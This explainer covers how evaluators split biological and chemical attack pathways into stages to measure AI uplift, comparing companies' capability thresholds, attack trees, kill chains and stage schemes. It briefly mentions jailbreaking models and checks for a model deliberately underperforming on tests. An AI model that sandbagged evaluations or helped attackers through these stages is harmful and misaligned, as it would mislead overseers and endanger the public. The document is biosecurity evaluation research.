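# Splitting physical misuse threat models into stages for AI capability evaluation

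## Why evaluators divide a physical attack into stages

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks under stated conditions, score its output, and treat the score as evidence of some broader ability. Physical misuse evaluations test whether an AI system makes it easier for someone to cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons. A full test would require carrying out an attack, so evaluators divide the route to harm into stages, test the stages for which they can find a safe substitute, and infer the rest.

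The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models, sorts tests of AI systems' biological capabilities by method. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-team exercises, experts probe a system interactively, much as someone trying to misuse it would. Controlled studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

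Tests also differ in what they examine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the work programme of an international group of evaluators that NTI helps convene, separates capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. Safeguard evaluations check whether the controls around a model hold, and uplift studies measure how access to AI changes what people achieve. A model that refuses a dangerous question does well on a safeguard test, but the refusal is not evidence that it lacks the answer. According to NTI, none of these tests directly measures biological risk.

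### Why a high score is not a risk estimate

Someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, uses this example to show that recall and recognition are different kinds of evidence, and then applies the point to biology. Testing whether a model can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show whether it can help a person whose own experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

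By early 2025 this had become a practical problem. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet an organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalled that it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do bench work they couldn't otherwise do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built one of the most widely cited virology benchmarks. In *2025 in Review*, its directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question.

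An evaluator needs more than a test score to infer risk. NTI lists the other premises: who the attacker is, the setting in which the AI system is available, the route to harm, and evidence that the capability would weaken a bottleneck on that route or make the harm more severe. Better answers to biology questions may add very little risk if the attacker lacks materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity. Evidence that a system can troubleshoot failures or operate scientific tools is a stronger sign of risk if that help lets the attacker complete a step they otherwise could not.

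Evaluators need to interpret low scores just as carefully. NTI accepts a low score as grounds for ruling out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators got the system's best performance. Otherwise, the test may have caused the result.

### The basic terms

To explain the vocabulary with a familiar crime, suppose a family wants to know how vulnerable their house is to burglary while they are on holiday.

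A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what general route, and where a new tool could help. The family's threat model might describe an opportunist with no special skills who climbs over the back wall to steal the jewellery, perhaps with a ladder. In AI evaluation, the new tool is the AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind uses threat models. The company's staff describe the most plausible routes to severe harm and the expected damage, then use these descriptions to decide which capabilities to test for.

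A pathway is one complete route from intention to harm within a threat model. For example, a burglar might climb over the wall, enter through the kitchen window and leave with the jewellery. Walking in at the front door with a copied key would be a different pathway. A stage is a part of a pathway with its own outcome, such as getting over the wall, that an observer can judge achieved or not.

Uplift is how much better people do with the AI system than with a stated baseline, which is whatever they would have used instead. A ladder gives a burglar a good deal of uplift over bare hands, but almost none over a stepladder already in the garden. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, similarly define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as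 a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as its baseline because it is the most accessible alternative. The word "uplift" suggests that the tool helps, but measured uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer for that reason, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

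A proxy is a harmless or partial task used in place of one that nobody can test. For example, a fire drill is a proxy for a fire. It shows whether people can find the stairs, but it is less informative about what they would do in smoke.

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Without enough of it, a test can understate what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists methods that include better prompts, extra training on the subject, software tools around the model, and getting past its safeguards. NTI points out that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can also change its score, and that reports do not always give the setting.

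Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to convey in writing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on a taxonomy with three kinds. The first is muscle memory, such as a cook's knife work. The second is judgement that people could write down but seldom do, such as knowing when dough has rested long enough. The third is know-how that a group holds jointly, such as how a restaurant's staff get forty plates out together. Anthropic's laboratory examples are the faint visual cues that go with the timing of a reaction, and the parts of a procedure that nobody recorded. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compares the written protocol to a recipe book, which will not by itself produce a Michelin-starred chef.

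### Inferring the whole from its parts

The central difficulty, as AISI notes, is that exploring the capability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators have to use proxies and gather evidence that they are good ones. Insurers can check their view of burglary against thousands of cases, but no comparable record exists for mass-casualty biological attacks.

In computer security, by contrast, evaluators can build a practice network and let an AI system attack it from start to finish without hurting anyone. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the expected harm from AI misuse in both cybersecurity and biology. For cyberattacks, they could draw on damage estimates and tests of this kind, and produced illustrative figures with large uncertainties. They concluded that the available evidence for biology was too thin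 to support any figure.

Dividing a biological attack into stages makes it easier to evaluate. Once a stage has its own outcome, evaluators can decide which harmless task resembles it, what sort of person should attempt that task, and which experts can grade the result. OpenAI, for example, tests for sensitive information across five stages from ideation to release, according to a company statement reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But evaluators must still infer the risk of a whole attack from the results for its stages. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) states that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about attack pathways and cannot definitively predict misuse.

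Evaluators then need to identify the stage that limits the attacker, or the bottleneck. AI assistance with a stage that the attacker could already manage adds little to the danger, however impressive it looks in a test. The bottleneck also varies with the attacker, since a stage that stops a novice may barely slow a trained biologist. NTI distinguishes AI that lowers barriers for people with little expertise from AI that extends what an already capable actor can do.

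The other question is whether tests of separate stages predict performance on the whole sequence. In a stage test, the evaluators supply everything that comes earlier. A person who passes every stage this way may still fail the full sequence, where their own mistakes in one stage affect the next. Stage tests can also underestimate an attacker. Study participants work to a deadline, whereas Shah and colleagues warn that a real attacker may put in far more effort than a developer's own testers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* reports that nobody yet knows whether even trials in a real laboratory overstate or understate real-world effects. The two questions are connected, because stage results that mislead about the sequence may also point to the wrong bottleneck.

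### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

AI developers have the most access to their models. OpenAI runs evaluations while a model is still in training, and Anthropic has run trials with the safeguards removed and monitors its platforms for signs of misuse. But developers are assessing their own products, and they know much less about attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that companies do not.

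The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in nearly the reverse position. Its staff of about 100 come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). As a state body, it can use national security information in its tests, but it depends on developers for access to their models. AISI asks them for a version trained to be helpful without the usual training to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, and enough time before release. Without that access, an evaluator may end up measuring the safeguards instead of the model's capabilities.

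SecureBio writes benchmarks, some of them public, licenses evaluations to several developers, and has done work for American and European government bodies. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their model or risk documents. This gives SecureBio an unusually wide view of how different companies' models perform on the same questions, though benchmarks measure only the model and not the person using it.

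*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt molecular biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025. A study that watches people work can catch manual and visual mistakes that no written test will reveal, but it takes months, during which developers release newer models.

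RAND, an American research institute, works largely with other people's evidence. Its researchers led the interviews with 16 practitioners that Paskov and colleagues report, and joined SecureBio in re-examining participants' transcripts from the Active Site trial. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, examines which benchmark questions still distinguish newer models from older ones. Such work can show where methods give conflicting results, but it is limited to the data that others release.

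### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

A detailed map of the stages, marking which are hard and where AI helps, could guide an attacker as well as an evaluator, so public accounts stay general. Specialists call this danger an information hazard. They also describe attention hazards, where publicity alone alerts people to a possibility they had not considered. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the research question, the broad method, the participants' background, the main findings and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models and in-depth methods should go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and for the gravest threats the full threat model should stay mostly private even within those networks. Specific weaknesses in a model should reach only those responsible for dealing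 with them. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI also keeps its methodology confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests.

These are good reasons, but they make evaluations harder for outsiders to check. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Published studies often omit important details of their methods. Paskov and colleagues repeatedly approached industry, but only one of their 16 interviewees worked for an AI company. Anterola and colleagues add that developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a company's own danger threshold.

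An outsider can usually confirm that a developer ran a certain kind of test and reported a certain result. It is much harder to check whether the tasks resembled the stage they stood for, whether the list of stages was complete, and whether the developer picked the right bottleneck, and the conclusion about risk depends on all three. Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The case for this is strong, because such evidence gives an attacker comparatively little help, and a developer may use it to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards.

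## Deciding which actor, harm and comparison to model

Before evaluators divide an attack into stages, they have to decide how skilled and well funded the attacker is, whether the weapon is a known one or a new design, how much harm an attack must cause to count, and which baseline to compare the AI system with. These choices affect which stages are worth testing, because the bottleneck varies with the attacker.

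### One model, several answers

Suppose an AI model can help with two tasks. Task T is well documented and belongs to a known pathway, while nobody has yet done task U. The figures below are invented.

| Who attempts it | Task | What they would otherwise use | Success without the model | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | T | Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
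| Novice | T | Today's internet | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Novice | T | A rival model already on sale | 20% | 20% | None |
| Trained biologist | T | Today's internet | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| Novice | U | Today's internet | 0% | 0% | None |
| Well-funded expert team | U | Today's internet | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

The model is the same in every row, but an evaluator could honestly report large uplift or none, depending on the row. Whether a gain matters also depends on the scale of harm. If task U led to a weapon that could kill dozens of people, the expert team's ten-point gain would be irrelevant to a company whose threshold is harm on the scale of a pandemic.

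The baseline is the easiest of these choices to overlook. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before the public had chatbots. Most trials with human participants, including Active Site's, use the current internet. The internet keeps improving, partly because of AI, so each new model may show only a small gain over it while attackers' total ability keeps rising. A fixed date avoids this problem but is hard to use in an experiment, because researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021.

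A company can also compare its model with those of its competitors. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic commits to assessing both the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies sell equally helpful models, each can truthfully claim to add almost nothing, even though together they have raised the novice's figure in the table from 2% to 20%.

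### How the companies' thresholds differ

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

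| Threshold | Actor | Weapon | Harm | Baseline in the wording | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | None | Significant help |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | Replacing a world-leading specialist |
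| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known | No figure | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful assistance |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Novel for the expert; regulated or novel if the model works alone | No figure | None | Enabling the expert, or completing the work without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any in the company's reference scenarios | Severe scale | None | Uplift that adds expected harm |

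Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds describe almost the same situation, in which someone with modest training tries to make a known weapon. The upper thresholds differ more, because OpenAI's Critical includes cases where the model runs the equipment itself and the attacker's skill hardly matters, while Anthropic's CB-2 always involves a human team.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes threat modelling that starts from the harm, looking for scenarios in which a model could give attackers meaningful uplift that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale. In their comparison of the companies' cyberattack thresholds, Anterola and colleagues call Google's approach outcome-oriented and OpenAI's capability-oriented. They point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High level without yet triggering Google's threshold. The biological thresholds differ in much the same way.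 Both require an evaluator to know what a novice can do with the model, but Google's also requires some idea of how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

The choice of actor also determines whom the safeguards must stop. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individuals and fairly small teams, including those who jailbreak a model (talk it out of its restrictions) or steal it opportunistically. For novel weapons, it recommends defences that hold against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has had trouble meeting the first, easier standard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without those filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the firms supplying the contractors could not have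 screened out even a CB-1 attacker. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has repeatedly revised the actor in its upper threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By November, its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 described this as raising a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic admitted that its understanding of such actors was limited. In February 2026, the actor was a moderately resourced group, such as a team with expert backing.

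Anthropic made the most disputed change on 26 May 2026 and covers it again in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The threshold had applied to AI that could "significantly help" such groups make novel weapons. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier. To meet the new threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team carry out the whole project, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

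Anthropic's stated reason was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, records that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision. There is a reasonable case for the change. The old wording gave evaluators little idea of where to draw the line, since a good textbook might significantly help a funded team. The new wording gives them a particular barrier to test, and the footnotes specify the team and the baseline. The revision also widened the threshold in one respect. In February, Anthropic's concern was damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough.

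The main objection is that replacing a specialist is only one way a model can help attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the new wording for considering only scarce expertise. A team that already has its specialist might use a model to finish in one year instead of three, or to try ten designs instead of one. These uses could make an attack more likely, but they wouldn't count as substitution.

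The new wording soon made a difference to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models. Those two conclusions would have been hard to reconcile under the old wording. Anthropic could reply that the uplift might not extend to novel weapons of the required severity, but the new wording still looks like more than a clarification.

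Its practical effect is smaller than the argument suggests, because Anthropic adds protections before a model crosses the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 LessWrong post, notes that the company introduced protections for both known and novel weapons with Mythos 5, despite reaching different conclusions about the two. The post proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model has weakened particular bottlenecks.

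### Where the newest models stand

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. It released version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

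In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the first of them had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announces the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates each field separately, so this rating does not measure the model's biology capabilities.

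Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses all four weapon classes as one domain. It includes outside testing and a check for whether the model deliberately underperforms. Because Google combines the classes and defines its level by expected harm, its verdicts do not translate directly into CB-1 or High.

### Novices or trained people?

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. Novices are far more numerous than experts, but each is much less likely to succeed. The dispute over which group to model is largely about which of these differences matters more.

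Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, an attacker has to pass a series of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, which means their skill and resources. The number of attackers falls steeply as power increases. They found that a successful attacker would probably be a powerful one, even though weak attackers are far more common. With fewer steps, however, a successful attack can quickly become more likely to come from a weak attacker.

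Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 novices each have a 30% chance of passing any step, and 100 experts each have a 90% chance. With ten steps, the expected number who finish is about 35 experts and 0.06 novices. With three steps, it is about 73 experts and 270 novices. AI that removes steps could therefore shift the danger towards novices. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits success, so help with all the easy steps may barely improve novices' chances of finishing. The curves are assumptions, and the model cannot show how many steps a real pathway has or who would want to attempt it.

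Some people expect experts to benefit first because a trained biologist knows what to ask, can often spot a wrong answer, and already has much of the tacit knowledge. An imperfect model may therefore be useful to an expert well before it can guide a novice through the work. Anthropic's assessments partly fit this pattern. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but considered the uplift from the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Experts can also fail with an imperfect model. In a trial with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 led to substantially higher scores and fewer critical errors than earlier models had, but the remaining errors still made the participants' plans unworkable.

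Experts may also be harder to stop. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

The case for modelling novices is that there are many of them and they can do less than experts without AI. Experts may already be able to make a known weapon, in which case AI changes little for them, as the trained biologist's row in the table illustrates. There are also very few experts, and states have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its threat models for known weapons involve large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a jailbreak that works on almost any request.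 With so many users, even a small increase in each person's chance of success could matter.

Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different weapons. So Anthropic and OpenAI pair novices with known weapons, and experts with novel ones. This leaves out a trained scientist who acts alone and wants to make a known weapon. Such a person is more skilled than the CB-1 actor and much poorer than the CB-2 team. Safeguards designed for novices may still hinder the scientist, but a test on novices will not measure how much the model helps someone with that training.

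### What the September 2026 cases add

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives some evidence about who tries to use AI for worrying biological work. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five biological cases, all involving scientists. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes the users as scientists and state-backed research groups.

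Anthropic could conclude that the research might have supported the development of biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than Leong's headline, because the same research can have a legitimate purpose and the user's purpose may not be clear from a chat log. The cases also do not measure uplift, because they cannot show what these scientists would have achieved without Claude.

The cases show that a threat model confined to novices would miss people whom Anthropic thought worth stopping. Whether experts are the greater danger remains unclear, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and a novice's clumsy request might be neither. The biological cases also involved only the company's less capable model families, not Fable or Mythos, so they are poor evidence of how much its strongest models would help an actor.

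### Why most published work is about biology

Chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios get far less public attention than biological ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers all three on a single page, while its biological section takes up about twelve pages and reports ten sets of results. The company said in its 2025 system cards that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own. It relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological testing, and does not publish the results.

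The thresholds have narrowed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered all four classes, but the current version names only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also sets thresholds for those two and lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for further research. Google keeps all four in its misuse assessment, but the section on jailbreak resistance in its Gemini 4 Argon report covers only chemical and biological harm.

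Evaluators have good reasons to put biology first. A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it starts, so a small group could in principle cause as much harm as would otherwise require large quantities of chemical or radioactive material. Nuclear weapons depend on materials and industrial plant that states guard closely, and better advice does not supply either. Much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear risk is also classified, which leaves the work to governments. In biology, evaluators can use ordinary laboratory tasks as proxies and recruit students or working scientists to attempt them.

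These reasons are weakest for chemical weapons, because at least one non-state group has completed such a pathway. A religious group in Japan carried out deadly chemical attacks in the 1990s.

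## Splitting the pathway into stages

Once evaluators have chosen an attacker, a weapon and a baseline, they have to divide the route to harm into stages. They draw on two methods from computer security: attack trees, which set out the different ways of reaching a goal, and kill chains, which follow one attack from start to finish.

### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with the example of opening a safe. The analyst writes the goal at the top, asks what would achieve it, and then asks the same question about each answer. Part of his tree, simplified, looks like this:

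- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Bribe the owner
    - Overhear it (AND)
      - Get the owner to say it
      - Listen to the conversation

Any one item under an OR is enough, so a thief who can cut the safe open doesn't need the combination. Under an AND, the thief needs every item, so listening is useless if the owner never says the combination.

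The analyst then gives each of the lowest items a value, such as its cost, and works upwards. An OR costs as much as the cheapest item below it, and an AND costs the sum of the items below it. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the owner of the secret. If the bribe goes up to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to the next cheapest method. Similarly, an AI model that makes one route easier adds little if the attacker already had a better one, and a model that fails on one route may still help with another.

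The values also depend on the attacker. Schneier writes that someone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. The same tree therefore needs different values for a novice than for a funded team.

Trees also suit a secretive field because a person can use the value at the top of a branch without seeing what lies beneath it. Schneier thought this would appeal to a national security agency that wanted to compartmentalise its knowledge of attacks. A biosecurity specialist could likewise assess a sensitive branch in private and share only the result, although everyone else would have to take that result on trust.

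A tree of this kind shows little about how an attack unfolds over time. An AND shows that the thief needs both items, but not which comes first, or what happens if the thief gets the first one wrong and has to go back. The tree also contains only what the analyst thought of. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a 2013 survey of such diagrams, says that every method based on the older threat tree begins with a feared event and reasons outwards from it. An analyst who follows that procedure may still miss some causes.

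### Kill chains

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) took the idea of a kill chain from American military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine calls this a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin and applied the idea to hackers trying to get into its network. Their chain has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

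They wrote it for defenders, who need to break only one link. In March 2009, the company's analysts saw three intrusion attempts, which they traced to the same attacker. The third used a software flaw that neither the defenders nor the software's maker knew about. But the attacker had reused parts of the earlier attempts, so the defenders were able to recognise the intrusion and stop it. The attacker had improved greatly at one phase but still failed because of weaknesses at others.

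A chain shows the order of events, which a tree leaves out. When analysts catch an intruder at a late phase, they can assume that the earlier phases succeeded and work backwards to find out how. But a chain shows only one route and makes every phase on it look necessary, even though a dishonest employee with a valid password could skip several of the seven phases.

Hutchins and colleagues could reconstruct real intrusions, but biological evaluators lack that kind of record. The Hutchins paper also mentions earlier chains for physical attacks, including one for improvised bombs that begins with the attackers' funding. None of the main biological schemes lists funding as a separate stage.

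Evaluators can combine the methods by using a tree to show the alternatives and a chain to describe each complete route through it. Anterola and colleagues recommend moving toward this approach for cyberattacks. Their model treats pathways as separate, although one attack can end with a stolen password, for example, and another can start with it.

### Four published schemes

Four schemes for dividing a biological attack are public, at least in outline. OpenAI's five stages and the six-stage chain that Anterola and colleagues derived partly from them resemble kill chains. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lists "critical steps" in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scheme, the Bacterial Biothreat Schema.

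| Scheme | Purpose | Main labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing whether a model gives sensitive information | Ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release |
| Anterola and colleagues | Estimating the chance that an attack succeeds | Ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery, evasion |
| xAI, August 2025 | Deciding where to place filters | Planning, circumvention, materials, methods |
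| Ackerman and colleagues | Organising benchmark questions | Bioweapon determination, target selection, agent determination, acquisition, production, weaponization, delivery and execution, attack enhancement, operational security |

The schemes have overlapping labels but serve different purposes. xAI needed subjects narrow enough for a filter to block without blocking ordinary biology, and chose them with outside specialists, including SecureBio and RAND. Its list has no heading for delivery. That would be a serious gap in a risk estimate, but it matters less for a filter, because stopping the attacker at an earlier step would be enough.

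Unlike the other lists, the one from Anterola and colleagues gives the main type of barrier at each stage. The barrier is information for ideation, physical obstacles and screening for acquisition, tacit knowledge for enhancement and formulation, physical and operational obstacles for delivery, and institutional obstacles for evasion. These labels show that a written test suits the first stage but is a poor fit for most of the others. The labels can go out of date because they reflect what stops people now, and Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are already weakening some of the physical and tacit barriers.

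The scenario that the paper matches to the companies' lower thresholds involves a novice, a known agent and a method from the literature. The novice has no obvious need to enhance anything, so treating enhancement as a stage that everyone must pass would make the novice's pathway look harder than it is. OpenAI's list has no enhancement stage, so it fits this actor better.

Ackerman and colleagues first described the process as a chain. A review of their draft by ten biosecurity experts showed that the process often loops back on itself and has alternative routes, so the team called it a "schema" instead. It has nine categories, divided into 27 elements and 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, as technical, operational or a mixture, and as applying to every attack or only to certain agents, objectives or pathways. The team published the categories and elements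 but restricts the full task list to vetted users, because the tasks listed in order could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

The schema's main addition is the operational side. Target selection, attack enhancement and operational security account for 25 of the 117 tasks. The schema's first category covers the decision to seek a biological weapon at all, which the team included because access to an AI model might make someone more confident of success and therefore more likely to try. A test of whether people can complete later stages would miss that effect. However, the team asked for tasks specific to biological weapons and set aside questions about terrorism in general, so a model that was very good at general planning could help an attacker without scoring well.

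Some frameworks do not use stages. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. This helps describe when a danger might arise, but an evaluator cannot use it to say how far along a pathway the AI system would take someone.

### What makes a division usable

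A stage needs an outcome that somebody can check, such as having the right combination to a safe, rather than a subject, such as how safes work. xAI's list includes theory, which is a subject, under materials. A company can measure how often its model answers questions about a subject, and xAI's standard for release is an answer rate below one in 20 on restricted queries. But nobody can observe an attacker completing theory. If evaluators treat a subject as a stage, their scores may rise with each new model even though nobody can name anything that people can now do that they couldn't before. Graders are also likely to disagree, because each has to decide what counts as enough.

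The success rate at each stage should also be measured only among people who completed the stages before it. Suppose 100 people start, 40 complete stage A, and 30 of those go on to complete stage B. The success rate at B is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Reporting 30% would count the 60 people who never reached B as failures at B. Multiplying that 30% by the 40% at A would then predict 12 finishers, when there were actually 30. This mistake is recognisable because success rates counted from the original 100 never rise from one stage to the next, which makes later stages seem harder even when they are easy.

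Anterola and colleagues define their stages in this conditional way and specify the type of attacker. A team with the hands-on skill to get through enhancement will probably do better than average at formulation. The 40 people who pass stage A may be more capable than the 60 who fail it, so testing stage B on a new group could give a misleadingly low result.

Where several routes can achieve the same outcome, the threat model should join them with OR. According to Anterola and colleagues, this applies to acquisition and delivery, and treating either as a single obstacle understates the chance of a successful attack. The error makes test results look reassuring. If a model gives no useful help with the one route that evaluators chose, they report a barrier, even though an attacker could take another route.

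Assuming that alternative routes fail independently can lead to the opposite mistake, overstating the chance of success. If three routes each work 20% of the time and fail for unrelated reasons, there is almost a 50% chance that at least one works. But if all three depend on a skill the attacker lacks, the extra routes add nothing. The paper leaves open whether acquisition and delivery have enough interchangeable routes, and suggests that the answer may depend on the attacker.

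Finally, a stage should be small enough to separate different kinds of barrier. For example, a stage might require both knowing a procedure and carrying it out by hand. An AI model might raise people's scores on the written part from 30% to 90%, while only 10% can do the manual part, with or without help. The average of the two scores would rise from 20% to 50%, even though at most 10% of people could complete the stage. A common sign that a stage is too large is that a written test and a practical trial of supposedly the same stage give contradictory results. Coarse categories have already distorted the analysis of one laboratory trial.

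Benchmark questions that aren't grouped by stage can understate or overstate a model's abilities. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions about tacit knowledge. If the 25% it answers correctly cover one task almost completely, the low total hides a real danger. Ten or 20 questions may also depend on the same ability, so one improvement can look like many.

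Splitting a pathway into smaller stages can have drawbacks. Every stage that an evaluator treats as required lowers the estimated chance of completing the pathway, so a long list that counts helpful tasks as required can make an attack seem almost impossible. The schema guards against this by distinguishing essential tasks from helpful ones. Each additional stage also needs a test or an expert's estimate.

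A result for a stage on one pathway may not hold for a stage with the same name on another. For one cyberattack scenario, Anterola and colleagues borrowed estimates from a study of ransomware, in which AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code. In earlier tests on a practice network more like their own scenario, the bottlenecks were moving through the network and getting data out. When they varied only those two estimates, the estimated chance of success ranged from about 5% to 12%, so they treat their central figure of 8.4% as a placeholder. An evaluator who reuses a result for "acquisition" or "delivery" from a different biological pathway risks the same kind of error.

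### Is avoiding detection a stage?

The schemes differ in where they place an attacker's efforts to avoid getting caught. xAI puts circumvention second. The Bacterial Biothreat Schema makes operational security a separate category, with 13 tasks. Anterola and colleagues list evasion sixth, after delivery, but their discussion of the full chain ends at delivery.

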